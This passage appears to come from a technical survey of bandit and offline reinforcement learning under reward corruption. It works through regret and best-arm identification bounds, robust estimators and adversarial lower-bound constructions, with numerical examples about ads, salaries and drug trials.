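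The average loss per round goes to zero only if C grows more slowly than T. If C = εT, the corruption term is proportional to T. With ten arms and ε = 0.01, the Exp3 bound allows an average loss of about 0.02 per round however long the run, and BARBAR's allows about 0.1. An adversary that can choose which rounds to corrupt can force some such loss, because the lower bound of C/2 becomes εT/2. But if each reward is false independently with probability ε, these bounds can be far too pessimistic. In the earlier example, equal amounts of corruption led to a regret of at least 500 under a budget and about 16 under random contamination.

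## Regret when a constant fraction of samples is false

Altschuler and colleagues argue that minimising cumulative regret is not a reasonable goal when false values can be arbitrary, because a single huge false value would make the total observed reward meaningless. They add that regret can still be a poor goal when rewards have a known but wide range, as the salaries do.

Later papers avoid the meaningless total by scoring the learner on true rewards. Basu and colleagues show that the expected regret is then each bad arm's gap times the expected number of times the learner plays that arm, summed over the bad arms. False rewards affect this sum only by changing which arms the learner plays, so the regret stays between zero and the largest gap times T, however large the false rewards are.

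The learner still has to estimate the true means, which it cannot do if rare rewards of any size may be either true or false. Papers on regret therefore assume that extreme true rewards are rare. Altschuler and colleagues avoid this assumption by comparing medians instead of means.

### One confidence width, two regimes

Suppose that after n plays of an arm, a robust estimate of its mean is within

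√(2 log T/n) + U

of the truth with high probability. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and U is the unavoidable bias, which we take to be the same for every arm. As in UCB, the learner plays the arm with the highest score, which is the estimate plus √(2 log T/n). It can leave U out of the score because adding the same constant to every arm does not change the choice.

The best arm's score is at least μ\* − U. The score of a bad arm with gap Δ is at most μ\* − Δ + U + 2√(2 log T/n). The learner therefore plays the bad arm only while

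2√(2 log T/n) ≥ Δ − 2U

If Δ is larger than 2U, this holds for at most 8 log T/(Δ − 2U)² plays, and the arm adds at most

8Δ log T/(Δ − 2U)²

to the regret. On clean data the bound is 8 log T/Δ, so contamination only replaces the gap in the number of plays with the effective gap, Δ − 2U. The regret is still logarithmic, even though the number of false rewards grows in proportion to T. If Δ is at most 2U, the condition may hold forever. The learner may then play the bad arm in every round and lose up to 2U each time.

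In the two-ad example, with click rates of 0.6 and 0.5, false rewards can lower the first ad's observed rate by 0.6ε and raise the second's by 0.5ε, so the effective gap is 0.1 − 1.1ε. The table gives the resulting bounds on the number of clicks lost.

| ε | Effective gap | Loss over a million rounds | Loss over a hundred million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.089 | 1,400 | 1,900 |
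| 0.05 | 0.045 | 5,500 | 7,300 |
| 0.08 | 0.012 | 77,000 | 102,000 |
| 0.10 | none | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |

If ε is 0.01, converting it to a budget of 10,000 over a million rounds and applying the Exp3 bound would allow a loss of about 21,000 instead of 1,400.

Regret changes from logarithmic to linear at ε = 1/11, or about 9.1%. At or above this fraction, the adversary can make the ads look identical, so any learner loses 0.05 clicks per round on average if each ad is equally likely to be the better one. In general, contamination can hide a difference in click rates of up to ε/(1 − ε), so the unavoidable loss per round is of order ε.

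We can combine the two regimes into a bound that holds for any gaps. An arm with a gap above 4U has an effective gap of at least Δ/2, so the learner plays it at most four times as often as the clean bound allows. Arms with smaller gaps cost at most 4U per round. The total is of order

√(KT log T) + UT

### Three robust algorithms

Three algorithms for ordinary bandits replace the average with a robust estimator. All three tolerate false values of any size and need an upper limit on ε, but make different assumptions about the true rewards and the adversary.

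| Algorithm | Source | Estimator | True rewards | Which samples are false | Limit on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crUCB | Niss and Tewari | Trimmed mean | Tails about as thin as a normal distribution's | The adversary chooses, up to a share ε of each arm's samples at any time | Depends on the smallest gap |
| HuberUCB | Basu and colleagues | Huber's estimator | Finite, known variance | Independent coin | Below 1/5 |
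| CRIMED | *CRIMED* | Median | Normal, known variance | Independent coin | Below 1/2 |

crUCB follows the derivation above closely. Its score is the trimmed mean plus a multiple of √(log t/n), without the constant part of the error. Niss and Tewari prove that the learner plays a bad arm at most about 64σ² log T/Δ² times, provided that

ε ≤ α ≤ Δ/(4(Δ + 4σ√(6 log T)))

where α is the share trimmed at each end and the Δ in this condition is the smallest gap. The worst-case regret is then of order σ√(KT log T), as on clean data. This does not require the false samples to fall at random, because the limit on each arm's share already rules out an early burst of false rewards.

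The condition on ε is very strict. For rewards between 0 and 1, a variant of the theorem replaces σ√(6 log T) with 1. For the two ads, this variant allows ε of at most about 0.6%, while the adversary, which chooses the false samples, would need to falsify 5% of samples to make the ads look alike. For larger fractions, up to 1/4, Niss and Tewari add a term to the regret that is of order ασT/(1 − 4α), ignoring logarithms.

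In simulations, crUCB did well with far more false samples than its theorem allows. Niss and Tewari used five arms that give ratings from 0 to 10, with a mean of 9 for the best arm and 8 for the others, over 1,000 rounds. Their theorem allows less than 1% of the ratings to be false in this setting. When 5% or 10% were false at random, crUCB's regret rose only slightly, and crUCB did better than UCB, Exp3 and two algorithms designed for both random and adversarial rewards. But when the false ratings all came at the start, every algorithm they tested performed poorly. They left out BARBAR, which is designed for such attacks, because its first epoch would have lasted the whole run.

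HuberUCB makes a weaker assumption about the tails. A share ε of false values can shift Huber's estimate by an amount proportional to βε, where β is the estimator's threshold. Basu and colleagues keep β at a constant value of at least 4σ. Algorithms for heavy-tailed but uncontaminated rewards raise the threshold in proportion to σ√n, which gives false values increasing influence as data accumulate and leads to linear regret.

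When the true rewards are symmetric and β is 4σ, HuberUCB's effective gap is

Δ(p − ε) − 32σε

where p is the probability that a true reward lies within 2σ of its mean, which is always at least 3/4. With ε at 0.01 and p at 3/4, the algorithm has logarithmic regret if the gap is above 0.43σ.

Skewed rewards add another bias, because Huber's estimator then doesn't converge to the mean even on clean data. Basu and colleagues bound this bias by 2σ²/β for each arm, where β is the estimator's threshold. A higher β reduces the bias but gives false values more influence. The best compromise is a β of order σ/√ε, and the gap must then exceed an amount of order σ√ε. This amount matches the error that Maity and Mitra proved unavoidable when only the variance is finite.

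Basu and colleagues also prove a lower bound for contaminated clicks, in which Δ(1 − ε) − 2εσ replaces the gap Δ. For click rates near one half, σ is about 1/2, so this quantity is about Δ(1 − ε) − ε, the effective gap in the two-ad example. When this effective gap g is small, any algorithm that does reasonably well on every instance must play the bad arm at least about log T/g² times for large T. The derivation above gave 8 log T/g², which is the same up to a constant factor.

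Large gaps do not remove the difficulty completely. If Δ is more than 2σ, the lower bound on the number of plays is

log T/[(1 − 2ε) log((1 − ε)/ε)]

which no longer depends on the gap. No single observation can settle which arm is better, since it may be false. Over a million rounds, the formula gives about 8 plays of the bad arm with ε at 0.1 and about 170 with ε at 0.4.

For normal rewards, *CRIMED* finds the exact boundary between the two regimes. Logarithmic regret is possible only if the gap is larger than

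2σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile of the standard normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. The result is 0.025σ for ε = 0.01, 0.28σ for ε = 0.1 and 1.9σ for ε = 0.4. It is twice the largest shift of the median, so it matches the 5,600 dollars in the salary survey.

Above this boundary, CRIMED has the lowest possible regret as T goes to infinity, including the constant in front of log T. For each arm, it measures how hard it would be to explain the observations if the arm were as good as the leader and the false rewards were as misleading as possible. It multiplies this measure by the arm's number of plays, adds the logarithm of that number, and plays the arm with the lowest result. An arm's result is low when the learner has little evidence that the arm is worse than the leader.

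The optimality may take a very long time to appear, because one remaining term in the regret bound is of order (log T)^0.99, which after a million rounds is only about 3% smaller than log T. But CRIMED worked well in a simulation with 10,000 rounds. The true means were 0.8, 0.9 and 1, σ was 0.5, and 1% of the rewards were false, with values around 10 for the two worse arms and −20 for the best. CRIMED's regret grew logarithmically and was lower than that of the algorithm of Basu and colleagues. A version that used ordinary averages had linear regret.

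### Worst-case regret and the tails of the rewards

These logarithmic bounds hold for a fixed gap that is large enough. In the worst case the gap is just small enough for the adversary to hide, and how small that is depends on the tails of the true rewards. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *On Private and Robust Bandits*, assume that the average of |reward|^k is at most 1 for some k of 2 or more. They prove that under Huber contamination the worst-case regret is at least of order

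√(KT) + ε^(1 − 1/k) × T

Their algorithm matches this up to logarithmic factors and an extra term of order K log T/ε, which arises because their estimator needs a minimum number of samples. They also require differential privacy, so changing any single reward must barely affect the probabilities of the learner's choices. Privacy adds a separate regret term that does not depend on ε.

The exponent 1 − 1/k comes from an estimator that sets to 0 every observation larger than M in absolute value, then averages the results. Two errors remain even with unlimited data.

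1. Removing large true rewards shifts the average by at most 1/M^(k−1).
2. False values that survive the cut shift it by at most εM.

The two are equal when M = ε^(−1/k), and each is ε^(1 − 1/k) at that point. For ε = 0.01, this shared value is 0.1 for k = 2, about 0.03 for k = 4, and close to 0.01 for very large k. Over a million rounds, the linear term is about 100,000 for k = 2 and 10,000 for very large k, compared with about 3,200 for √(KT) with ten arms.

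Cutting off values far from zero works because the assumption also keeps the true means close to zero. When only the spread of the rewards is limited, Wu and colleagues first use a histogram to find roughly where most observations lie, then cut off values far from that point. This version needs a known range for the means and an ε below about 0.13.

Bounded rewards are the easiest case. If the true samples lie in a known interval, the learner can set its cutoffs at the ends of that interval, which gives an error with a better dependence on ε than the general bound. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) uses this method in reinforcement learning under Huber contamination.

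### Contextual bandits with a wide range of rewards

Knowing the range of the rewards helps much less when that range is far wider than the noise. In a contextual bandit, rewards can vary widely across contexts and actions, even if each reward is highly predictable once the learner knows the right weights. Chen and colleagues give the example of a robotic arm, where some actions need orders of magnitude more torque than others but the outcome of each is fairly certain.

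The true rewards follow the same model as the responses in their regression problem, with range R and noise of size σ, and the noise has thin tails. An adversary may also choose the contexts. False rewards can have any value, and ε can be any fixed number below 1/2. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and has regret of order

σε√(K log(1/ε)) × T

plus terms that grow more slowly than T. With five actions, σ = 1, R = 100 and ε = 0.01, the linear term is about 0.05 per round, ignoring constants. Earlier analyses had an extra factor of R, even for normally distributed contexts. A loss of order εR would be about 1 per round here.

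The linear term does not depend on R because the learner can compare each observed reward with a prediction. If the weights are right, a true reward usually differs from its prediction by about σ, so a false reward that differs by 50σ is easy to detect, however large the prediction is. The adversary can do lasting harm only with errors small enough to be mistaken for noise, up to about σ√log(1/ε). If a fraction ε of the rewards have such errors, the predictions shift by about εσ√log(1/ε).

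But the learner does not know the right weights at the start, and it might choose weights that dismiss informative true observations as false. In the earlier drug trial, for example, it could dismiss the data from all 50 carriers of the gene variant and conclude that the drug has no effect. Chen and colleagues prevent this by alternating between two steps.

1. Given the current weights, the learner chooses which observations to keep, favouring those with small errors. It may discard only about a share ε, and what it keeps must retain about 1 − ε of the variation in the features in every direction.
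2. It fits new weights to these observations by least squares.

Discarding all the carriers would violate the condition in step 1, because it would leave no variation in carrier status. The genuine observations satisfy the condition with high probability, because coin tosses remove carriers and non-carriers at about the same rate. If ε is above 1/3, the alternation can settle on a rule that fits the false observations, so Chen and colleagues use a different method for ε between 1/3 and 1/2.

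To predict online, the learner keeps its current weights and regularly fits new ones to the recent rounds. It changes its weights only if the two sets give clearly different predictions. Chen and colleagues limit the number of these changes, and the total squared prediction error E is then of order σ²ε² log(1/ε) × T, plus slower-growing terms. An existing reduction turns these predictions into a bandit algorithm with regret of order √(KTE), which gives the bound above.

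The dependence on ε is nearly optimal. In the special case of an ordinary bandit with normal rewards, contamination can hide a gap of about 2.5εσ for small ε, so any learner loses about 1.25εσ per round on some instance. The range R still appears in the slower-growing terms, so it affects how many rounds pass before the linear term dominates.

### Why convex losses fail

The usual way to make regression robust is to replace squared error with a loss such as absolute error or Huber's, which limits the influence of distant observations. Both are convex, meaning they never rise more slowly as the error grows. Chen and colleagues prove that no convex loss can match their algorithm on all problems.

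Their example has a single feature. Let σ be 1, R be 1,000 and ε be 0.1. The feature is 1/1,000 in nearly all observations and −1 in about one in 10,000. The adversary raises the false responses where the feature is 1/1,000. With absolute error, the fitted prediction there follows the median response, which moves by about 0.1. To change that prediction by 0.1, the weight has to change by 100, so the prediction for the rare observations is off by 100. The average squared error is then about

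(1/10,000) × 100² = 1

compared with about 0.02 for the method of Chen and colleagues, ignoring constants.

Squared error would give the rare observations much more influence, since an error of 100 adds 10,000 to the loss, but it would give a distant false response the same influence. A convex loss that limits the influence of false outliers also limits the influence of rare true observations, which in this example are the best evidence about the weight. The method of Chen and colleagues can treat the two differently because it selects which observations to keep.

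For any convex loss, there is some problem on which the average squared error is at least of order ε³Rσ. This exceeds the unavoidable error of order ε²σ² only when the range R is larger than σ/ε, so with ε at 0.01 the range must be more than 100 times the noise σ. For narrower ranges, this result does not rule out that Huber's loss achieves an error of order ε²σ².

Tani and Futami's 2026 algorithm also uses Huber's loss, for linear contextual bandits whose total corruption is at most C. Its regret has a corruption term of dC when the noise has finite variance. If a share ε of the rewards is false and each is off by up to R, then C can reach about εRT, and the bound allows a loss of order dεR per round. The term linear in T therefore depends on R, unlike the one in Chen and colleagues' bound.

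## Identifying the best arm

In best-arm identification, only the learner's final answer counts, so false rewards matter only if they still bias its estimates when it chooses an arm. With a fixed corruption budget C, this bias fades as samples accumulate, but with a contamination fraction ε, the unavoidable bias U remains. The learner can therefore overcome a fixed C by taking more samples, but contamination may prevent it from finding the best arm however many samples it takes.

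### Outlasting a fixed budget

Suppose the learner knows C and samples two arms equally often until their confidence intervals no longer overlap. With n samples of each arm, the widened intervals of Lykouris and colleagues are sure to separate once

4√(L/n) + 4C/n < Δ

where L is the same logarithmic factor as before. This is a quadratic inequality in √n, and its solution is

n > (4/Δ²) × (√L + √(L + CΔ))²

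The right-hand side is at most 16L/Δ² + 8C/Δ. Without corruption, the learner would need 16L/Δ² samples per arm, so the budget adds at most 8C/Δ.

No learner can avoid needing on the order of C/Δ extra rounds, because an adversary with budget C can hide a difference of Δ between two click rates for 2C/Δ rounds. It does this by moving both rates to their midpoint, which uses Δ/2 of the budget per round.

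Suppose C is 100, the permitted probability of error is 1% and the longest possible run is a hundred million rounds. With a gap of 0.1, the learner needs up to 39,000 samples per arm on clean data and at most 8,000 more under corruption. With a gap of 0.01, it needs up to 3.9 million and at most 80,000 more. Corruption raises the upper bound on samples by about 20% in the first case but only 2% in the second, because the number needed on clean data grows faster than the number of extra samples as the gap shrinks.

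### The effective gap

More samples cannot make up for contamination in the same way. Altschuler and colleagues therefore replace the gap with the effective gap, which assumes the worst about both arms. If the best arm has true median m\* and unavoidable bias U\*, and another arm has m and U, the effective gap is

(m\* − U\*) − (m + U) = Δ − U\* − U

If two arms have medians of 1.0 and 0.5 and an unavoidable bias of 0.1 each, false samples can lower the first observed median to 0.9 and raise the second to 0.6, leaving an effective gap of 0.3. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the learner needs (0.5/0.3)² ≈ 2.8 times as many as on clean data.

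The table shows how quickly this factor grows with ε when the true values of each arm are uniform on an interval of length 2 and the adversary is oblivious or prescient, so U = ε/(1 − ε).

| ε | U for each arm | Effective gap (true gap 0.5) | Samples relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.30 | 2.8 |
| 0.15 | 0.176 | 0.15 | 12 |
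| 0.19 | 0.235 | 0.03 | 260 |
| 0.20 | 0.250 | 0 | impossible |

A malicious adversary can cause a bias of 2ε, so it hides the gap completely at ε = 0.125. Once the effective gap is zero or negative, the adversary can make the observed medians equal. Altschuler and colleagues show that no algorithm can then be right more than half the time in the worst case, even with unlimited samples.

A learner can still avoid very bad arms in that situation. If it samples all K arms equally and chooses the one with the highest observed median, that arm's effective gap is at most α with probability 1 − δ after on the order of (K/α²) log(K/δ) samples. The arm's true median is then at most α + U\* + U below that of the best arm. If U is 0.1 for every arm, this bound cannot fall below 0.2, however many samples the learner takes.

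Altschuler and colleagues prove their results for any problem in which the learner can measure an arm's quality only up to some fixed error, such as a survey that asks for decade of birth and so can never reveal the exact median age. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) studies a related problem in which a language model grades the output of several service systems, and its bias may differ between systems. For example, the model might give two systems average scores of 0.8 and 0.7 when human experts would give them 0.6 and 0.7. The paper proves that no algorithm can reliably choose the best system from the model's scores alone, because two cases with different best systems can produce identical scores. Its solution is to pay for some human audits, which measure the bias directly.

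### Successive elimination with medians

When every bad arm has a positive effective gap, a small change to the elimination algorithm is enough.

1. Sample each remaining arm once and compute the median of all its samples so far.
2. Drop every arm whose median is more than 2w below the highest one, where w is the ordinary sampling error at that point.
3. Repeat until one arm remains.

The threshold 2w does not include U. With high probability, the best arm's observed median is at least m\* − U\* − w, and any other arm's is at most m + U + w. The best arm trails any other arm by at most 2w minus the effective gap, so the learner never drops it. A bad arm trails the best one by at least the effective gap minus 2w, so the learner drops it once w is below a quarter of the effective gap. In the example, w has to fall to 0.075, while 0.125 is enough on clean data.

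Since w shrinks like 1/√n, the total number of samples is at most of order

Σ 1/(effective gap)² × log(K/(δ × effective gap))

summed over the bad arms, where δ is the permitted probability of error. Medians also need a minimum number of samples before their error bound holds, so the learner starts with a short exploration phase. If the true distributions are well behaved between their 10th and 90th percentiles and ε is 0.1, this phase takes about 17 samples per arm, multiplied by a logarithmic factor.

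Altschuler and colleagues prove a lower bound of order Σ 1/(effective gap)² × log(1/δ). In the example, the adversary lowers the best arm by 0.1 and raises the other by 0.1, so the problem looks to the learner like a clean one with a gap of 0.3. An algorithm that beat this bound on the contaminated problem would also solve the clean one faster than known lower bounds allow. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor logarithmic in the number of arms.

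The learner can also use its samples to judge how good the chosen arm is. For example, Pat might want to find a figure that at least 80% of salaries in the chosen department exceed. Altschuler and colleagues estimate the median distance of the salaries from their median and subtract a multiple of it from the observed median, with an allowance for contamination. This gives guarantees for a range of percentages at once, without additional samples.

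### Why the best arm has to survive

On clean data, some algorithms, such as Median Elimination and Exponential-Gap Elimination, need fewer samples than successive elimination. They may drop the best arm as long as a nearly best one survives. The best remaining arm may be slightly worse after each round, but the allowed loss halves each time, so the total loss stays below a chosen limit.

Altschuler and colleagues explain why this reasoning fails under contamination. Let arms A, B and C have medians of 1.00, 0.79 and 0.60, with U at 0.1 for each, and let the learner accept any arm with an effective gap of at most 0.05. B's effective gap is 0.01, so it is acceptable. But if the learner eliminates A and keeps both B and C, the adversary can make C look better than B, because their medians differ by 0.19 and the adversary can hide any difference up to 0.20. The learner then names C, which has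 an effective gap of 0.20 and which it could have ruled out by comparison with A.

Each time the learner eliminates its best remaining arm, the highest mean reward still available can fall by another 2U, and this amount does not halve from round to round. An algorithm for contaminated data must therefore keep the best arm until it has eliminated all unacceptable arms.

A total budget limits the harm from losing the best arm. In the algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues for linear bandits with an unknown budget C, the adversary can make the learner eliminate the best arm in an epoch by using more corruption than the learner allowed for, but an arm that is almost as good survives. The adversary can repeat the attack in later epochs, but every attack draws on the same budget.

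### Means instead of medians

The arm with the highest median may not have the highest mean, and medians are of little use for clicks. Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, therefore use trimmed means to find the arm with the highest mean. They assume that:

- the true rewards have tails about as thin as a normal distribution's, with a known spread σ;
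- the adversary is oblivious;
- the learner knows an upper limit on ε, which is below one half;
- every bad arm has a positive effective gap.

The unavoidable bias is then of order σε√log(1/ε).

Mukherjee and colleagues give two algorithms. The first is successive elimination with trimmed means in place of medians. The second repeatedly compares the leading arm with its closest rival and samples whichever has the wider confidence interval. The usual analysis of the second no longer works because losses from contamination add up. They repair the analysis by making the learner sample every arm at least √t times by round t, but their bound on the algorithm's average number of samples holds only in the limit as the permitted probability of error goes to zero.

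For very small δ, the second algorithm needs on average at most about

log(1/δ) × max(8K/ε², 64H)

samples, where H is the sum of 2σ²/(effective gap)² over the arms, counting the best arm with the smallest effective gap. No algorithm can need fewer than about H × log(1/δ). The term 8K/ε² grows as contamination becomes rarer, because the learner trims a smaller share and needs more samples to do so reliably. With ten arms, σ = 1, effective gaps of 0.5, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this term gives 3.7 million samples, while the other gives 24,000. If all bad arms have the same effective gap, the algorithm is optimal up to a constant only when that gap is below about 4σε, here 0.04. A learner can reduce the first term by assuming a larger ε, but it then has to accept a larger bias.

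Mukherjee and colleagues trim a fraction ε/2 of the samples from each end. If 100 of 1,000 samples are false and enormous, trimming with ε = 0.1 removes only 50 of them, and the other 50 can move the average by any amount. To guard against such values, the learner has to set ε to more than twice the true fraction of false samples.

Most comparisons in the experiments used ε = 0.1, and the data included ratings of cartoon captions and measurements of how well compounds inhibit certain enzymes. The algorithm that compares the leader with its closest rival needed the fewest samples, but it used narrower confidence intervals than the theory supports. With the intervals from the theory, elimination with trimmed means did better. On simulated normal rewards, elimination with medians did slightly better than elimination with trimmed means.

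### A budget that acts like a fraction

*Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking* (Zhong, Cheung and Tan, 2021) uses a total corruption budget C for identification, whereas the work discussed so far fits the view that fractions suit identification. Its example is a company that has ten candidate vaccines and can afford 1,000 tests, some on subjects who do not meet the entry criteria and so give misleading results. The number of samples T is fixed, and the learner does not know C. It chooses a number u between 1 and K and proceeds as follows.

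1. Divide the T rounds into ⌈log_u K⌉ phases of equal length N, where the brackets mean rounding up.
2. In each round, draw one of the remaining arms uniformly at random.
3. At the end of phase m, divide each arm's total observed reward in that phase by its expected number of draws.
4. Keep the K/u^m arms with the highest averages, rounding up, and start the next phase with fresh data.

With ten arms and u = 2, there are four phases, which leave five, three, two and finally one arm.

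With random draws, corruption of C_m in phase m moves an arm's average by at most about 2C_m/N. If the learner drops the best arm, every survivor must have had an average at least as high, so its true gap is at most 4C_m/N plus sampling error. With enough samples, sampling error accounts for at most half of this gap, so the gap is at most 8C_m/N. This holds for all the survivors, so mistakes in later phases do no further harm. With high probability, the suboptimality of the final arm is therefore at most

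8C⌈log_u K⌉/T

For ten arms and u = 2, this is 32C/T. If the second-best arm is 0.32 worse than the best, the learner finds the best arm when C/T is below 0.01.

The probability of failure falls exponentially in T, but the constants are large. If all nine other arms have a gap of 0.32, the bound on this probability drops below 1% only after about 720,000 samples. With the company's 1,000 tests, the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee.

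The guaranteed limit on suboptimality depends on C only through the corruption rate C/T. For a fixed budget of 100, the limit is 3,200/T, which goes to zero as T grows. If C is always 0.5% of T, the limit stays at 0.16 however many samples the learner takes, much as U does under contamination. A budget model can therefore describe identification well, but a budget proportional to T leads to the same kind of limit as a contamination fraction.

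A larger u gives fewer phases and more tolerance for corruption, but the learner takes longer to concentrate on the leading arms. Suppose there are 1,000 arms, of which one is 0.05 worse than the best and the others are 0.5 worse. The bounds of Zhong and colleagues imply that a learner with u = 2 needs about a tenth as many samples as one with a single phase (u = 1,000), but tolerates only a tenth of the corruption rate.

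They also prove that if the corruption rate C/T exceeds 2Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best arms, no algorithm can be right with probability much above one half on every problem. Their adversary lowers the best arm's rewards until that arm looks as far below the second-best as it really is above it. Moving the two arms' rewards towards each other until they look equal needs a rate of only Δ/2. With a gap of 0.32, identification is therefore impossible from a rate of about 0.16, while the guarantee for u = 2 holds only up to a rate of 0.01.

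### Why the draws must be random

Sequential Halving, the standard algorithm that Zhong and colleagues modify, also halves the set of arms in each phase. But it samples the arms on a fixed schedule, so the adversary knows when the best arm will be sampled.

Suppose there are 32 arms and 1.6 million rounds, and the best arm has a mean reward of 0.6 while the others have 0.5. Sequential Halving has five phases of 320,000 rounds and samples each arm 10,000 times in the first phase. If the adversary lowers the best arm's rewards by an average of 0.2 over those 10,000 samples, the arm looks worse than all the others and the learner drops it. This uses a corruption budget of 2,000, or 0.125% of the number of rounds.

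If the learner draws arms at random, the adversary needs a budget of 64,000 to have the same effect, because it has to corrupt all 320,000 rounds of the phase. A budget of 2,000 can then move the best arm's average by only about 0.006. In general, the fixed schedule makes the guarantee on suboptimality worse by a factor of K. In simulations with attacks on the best arm, the randomised algorithm identified that arm more often than Sequential Halving or a fixed schedule that sampled all arms equally.

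### When all rewards may be adversarial

Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues go further in *Best of both worlds* (2018) and let an adversary choose every reward before the run starts. The learner must name the arm with the highest total reward, including any corruption. They prove that drawing all arms uniformly at random throughout is essentially optimal in this setting, and computer-checked proofs confirm their main results.

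Their target differs from that of Altschuler and colleagues, who want the arm that would be best without corruption. But under a budget, the two targets are often the same arm. The adversary can change each arm's average over the whole run by at most C/T so, apart from chance variation in the true rewards, the best arm still has the highest observed total if 2C/T is below Δ. Uniform draws therefore work for any corruption rate below Δ/2, the rate at which the adversary can make the two arms look identical. The remaining gap, Δ − 2C/T, has the same form as the effective gap, with C/T in place of U.

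With ten arms, a gap of 0.32 and a corruption rate of 0.01, the bound for uniform draws puts the probability of error below 1% after about 7,200 samples, if we ignore chance variation in the true rewards. The bound of Zhong and colleagues requires about a hundred times as many samples, but their adversary is stronger because it can react to the learner's earlier choices.

Uniform sampling wastes draws when many arms are clearly bad. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that no learner can achieve the best possible rates on both clean and adversarial rewards. Consider 200 arms whose gaps grow with the square root of their rank. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner that also withstands adversarial rewards needs about ten times as many samples on clean data as one designed only for clean data, and uniform sampling needs about a hundred times as many. As a compromise, their algorithm draws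 the arm currently ranked k-th with probability proportional to 1/k. It never stops sampling any arm, and its error rates nearly match the lower bounds for both kinds of reward.

*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits* (2026) extends a similar model to linear bandits, where observing one arm also gives information about others. It gives the first lower bound, for a fixed number of samples, that depends on which arms are available.

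## Learning a policy from data that is partly false

A learner trying to identify the best arm can overcome a fixed corruption budget by taking more samples. An offline learner has no way to collect more data. It learns from a dataset that someone else has already collected, and an adversary may have altered that dataset before the learner sees it.

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) start with a clean dataset of N records, each of which gives a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. An adversary inspects the whole dataset and replaces any εN records it chooses. It can change every entry in those records and set the rewards to any number. This is chosen-fraction contamination, although Zhang and colleagues trace it to Huber's model.

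The environment is a linear Markov decision process with d known features and H steps per episode. If there are few states and actions, each state-action pair can have its own feature, in which case d is the number of pairs.

### Attacking the least-sampled pair

Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a suboptimality below the order of dHε, no matter how many records it has, and even if the learner decides in advance how often each pair should appear in the data.

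Among d pairs, at least one makes up at most 1/d of the records. The adversary uses its whole allowance on that pair, so the share of false records there can reach dε instead of ε.

Suppose a website has records of 10,000 showings of 50 ads, 200 for each ad, and ε is 0.01. An episode is a single showing, so H is 1, and the adversary can falsify 100 records. Ad A has a click rate of 0.50. The records of ad B contain 150 clicks, a rate of 0.75, and all other ads do badly. There are two explanations:

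1. All the records are genuine, and ad B has a click rate of 0.75.
2. Ad B has a click rate of 0.25, which produced 50 clicks, and the adversary turned 100 of the other 150 records into clicks.

The attack in the second case moves ad B's average by dε = 0.5. The learner sees the same data in both cases. It loses 0.25 clicks per showing if it chooses ad A in the first case or ad B in the second. Having a million records would not reduce this loss, because the adversary could then falsify 10,000 of ad B's 20,000 records.

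For longer episodes, the proof uses an environment in which the learner moves through a tree of states to a final state and stays there for at least about half of the episode. A wrong choice in the final state loses the same amount of reward at every remaining step, which produces the factor H.

Once d reaches 1/ε, the adversary can falsify every record of the least-sampled pair. With 100 ads and 100 records of each, the dataset would contain no reliable information about ad B.

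This attack only requires the adversary to change rewards. The adversary doesn't need to see the data if it knows how often each pair appears on average, but it must be able to choose which records to falsify. If records were falsified independently at random, only about two of ad B's 200 records would be false, and the ad's average reward would move by about 0.01.

As in the drug trial, coin tosses protect the learner much less if the adversary can also rewrite the inputs, which here are the state and action. The adversary could then turn all of its roughly 100 false records into clicks on ad B, raising the ad's observed click rate from 0.25 to about 0.50. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies environments that react to the policy in use, excludes this attack by assuming that the states and actions recorded in an offline dataset are genuine.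 It applies Huber contamination only to the rewards and next states.

### Why the number of features matters

Robust estimates of a mean do not have this problem. For a normal distribution in any number of dimensions, known estimators have an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)) given enough data.

Suppose 10,000 people each report the same 50 body measurements, and 100 of their records are false. Then 1% of the data for each measurement is false. But if each person reports only one measurement, with 200 reports for each, an adversary can put all 100 false reports into the data for a single measurement and make half of it false. An offline learner is in the same position, because each record gives the reward of only one state-action pair. Zhang and colleagues describe this as many separate estimation tasks whose data arrive as one mixture, so the adversary can concentrate on a single task.

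### What a robust learner can achieve

Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode.

1. Divide the records at random into H groups, one for each step.
2. For the last step, fit the feature weights by a regression method that tolerates a share ε of false data.
3. If the data cover some pairs poorly, subtract a penalty from the predictions, which is larger for poorly covered pairs.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and treat that result as the state's value.
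5. Repeat for the previous step, predicting the reward plus the value of the next state.

Suppose first that the data cover everything, and let ξ measure how well they cover the worst-covered direction in feature space. If each pair has its own feature, ξ is the share of records that belong to the least-sampled pair. No penalty is then necessary, and the suboptimality is at most of order

(σ + H)H² × ε/ξ

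plus a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√N, where σ is the size of the noise in the rewards. Since ξ cannot exceed 1/d, the best possible value of this bound is of order dH³ε when σ is at most H. It matches the lower bound in d and ε but is larger by a factor of H². For the 50 ads, ε/ξ is 0.5. If the rarest ad had only 0.5% of the records, ε/ξ would be 2 and the bound would guarantee nothing.

For data without full coverage, Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee relative to any policy that the data do cover. Let κ be the largest ratio between how often that policy uses a pair and how often the pair appears in the data. If a treatment plan uses a certain drug at 10% of visits and the drug appears in 2% of the records, the ratio for that drug is 5. Drugs that the plan never uses don't matter. (For general features, κ compares directions in feature space instead of pairs.) When σ is at most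 H, the learner's policy is worse than the plan by at most the order of

dH²√(κε)

plus sampling error. To set the penalty, the learner needs to know ε or an upper limit on it.

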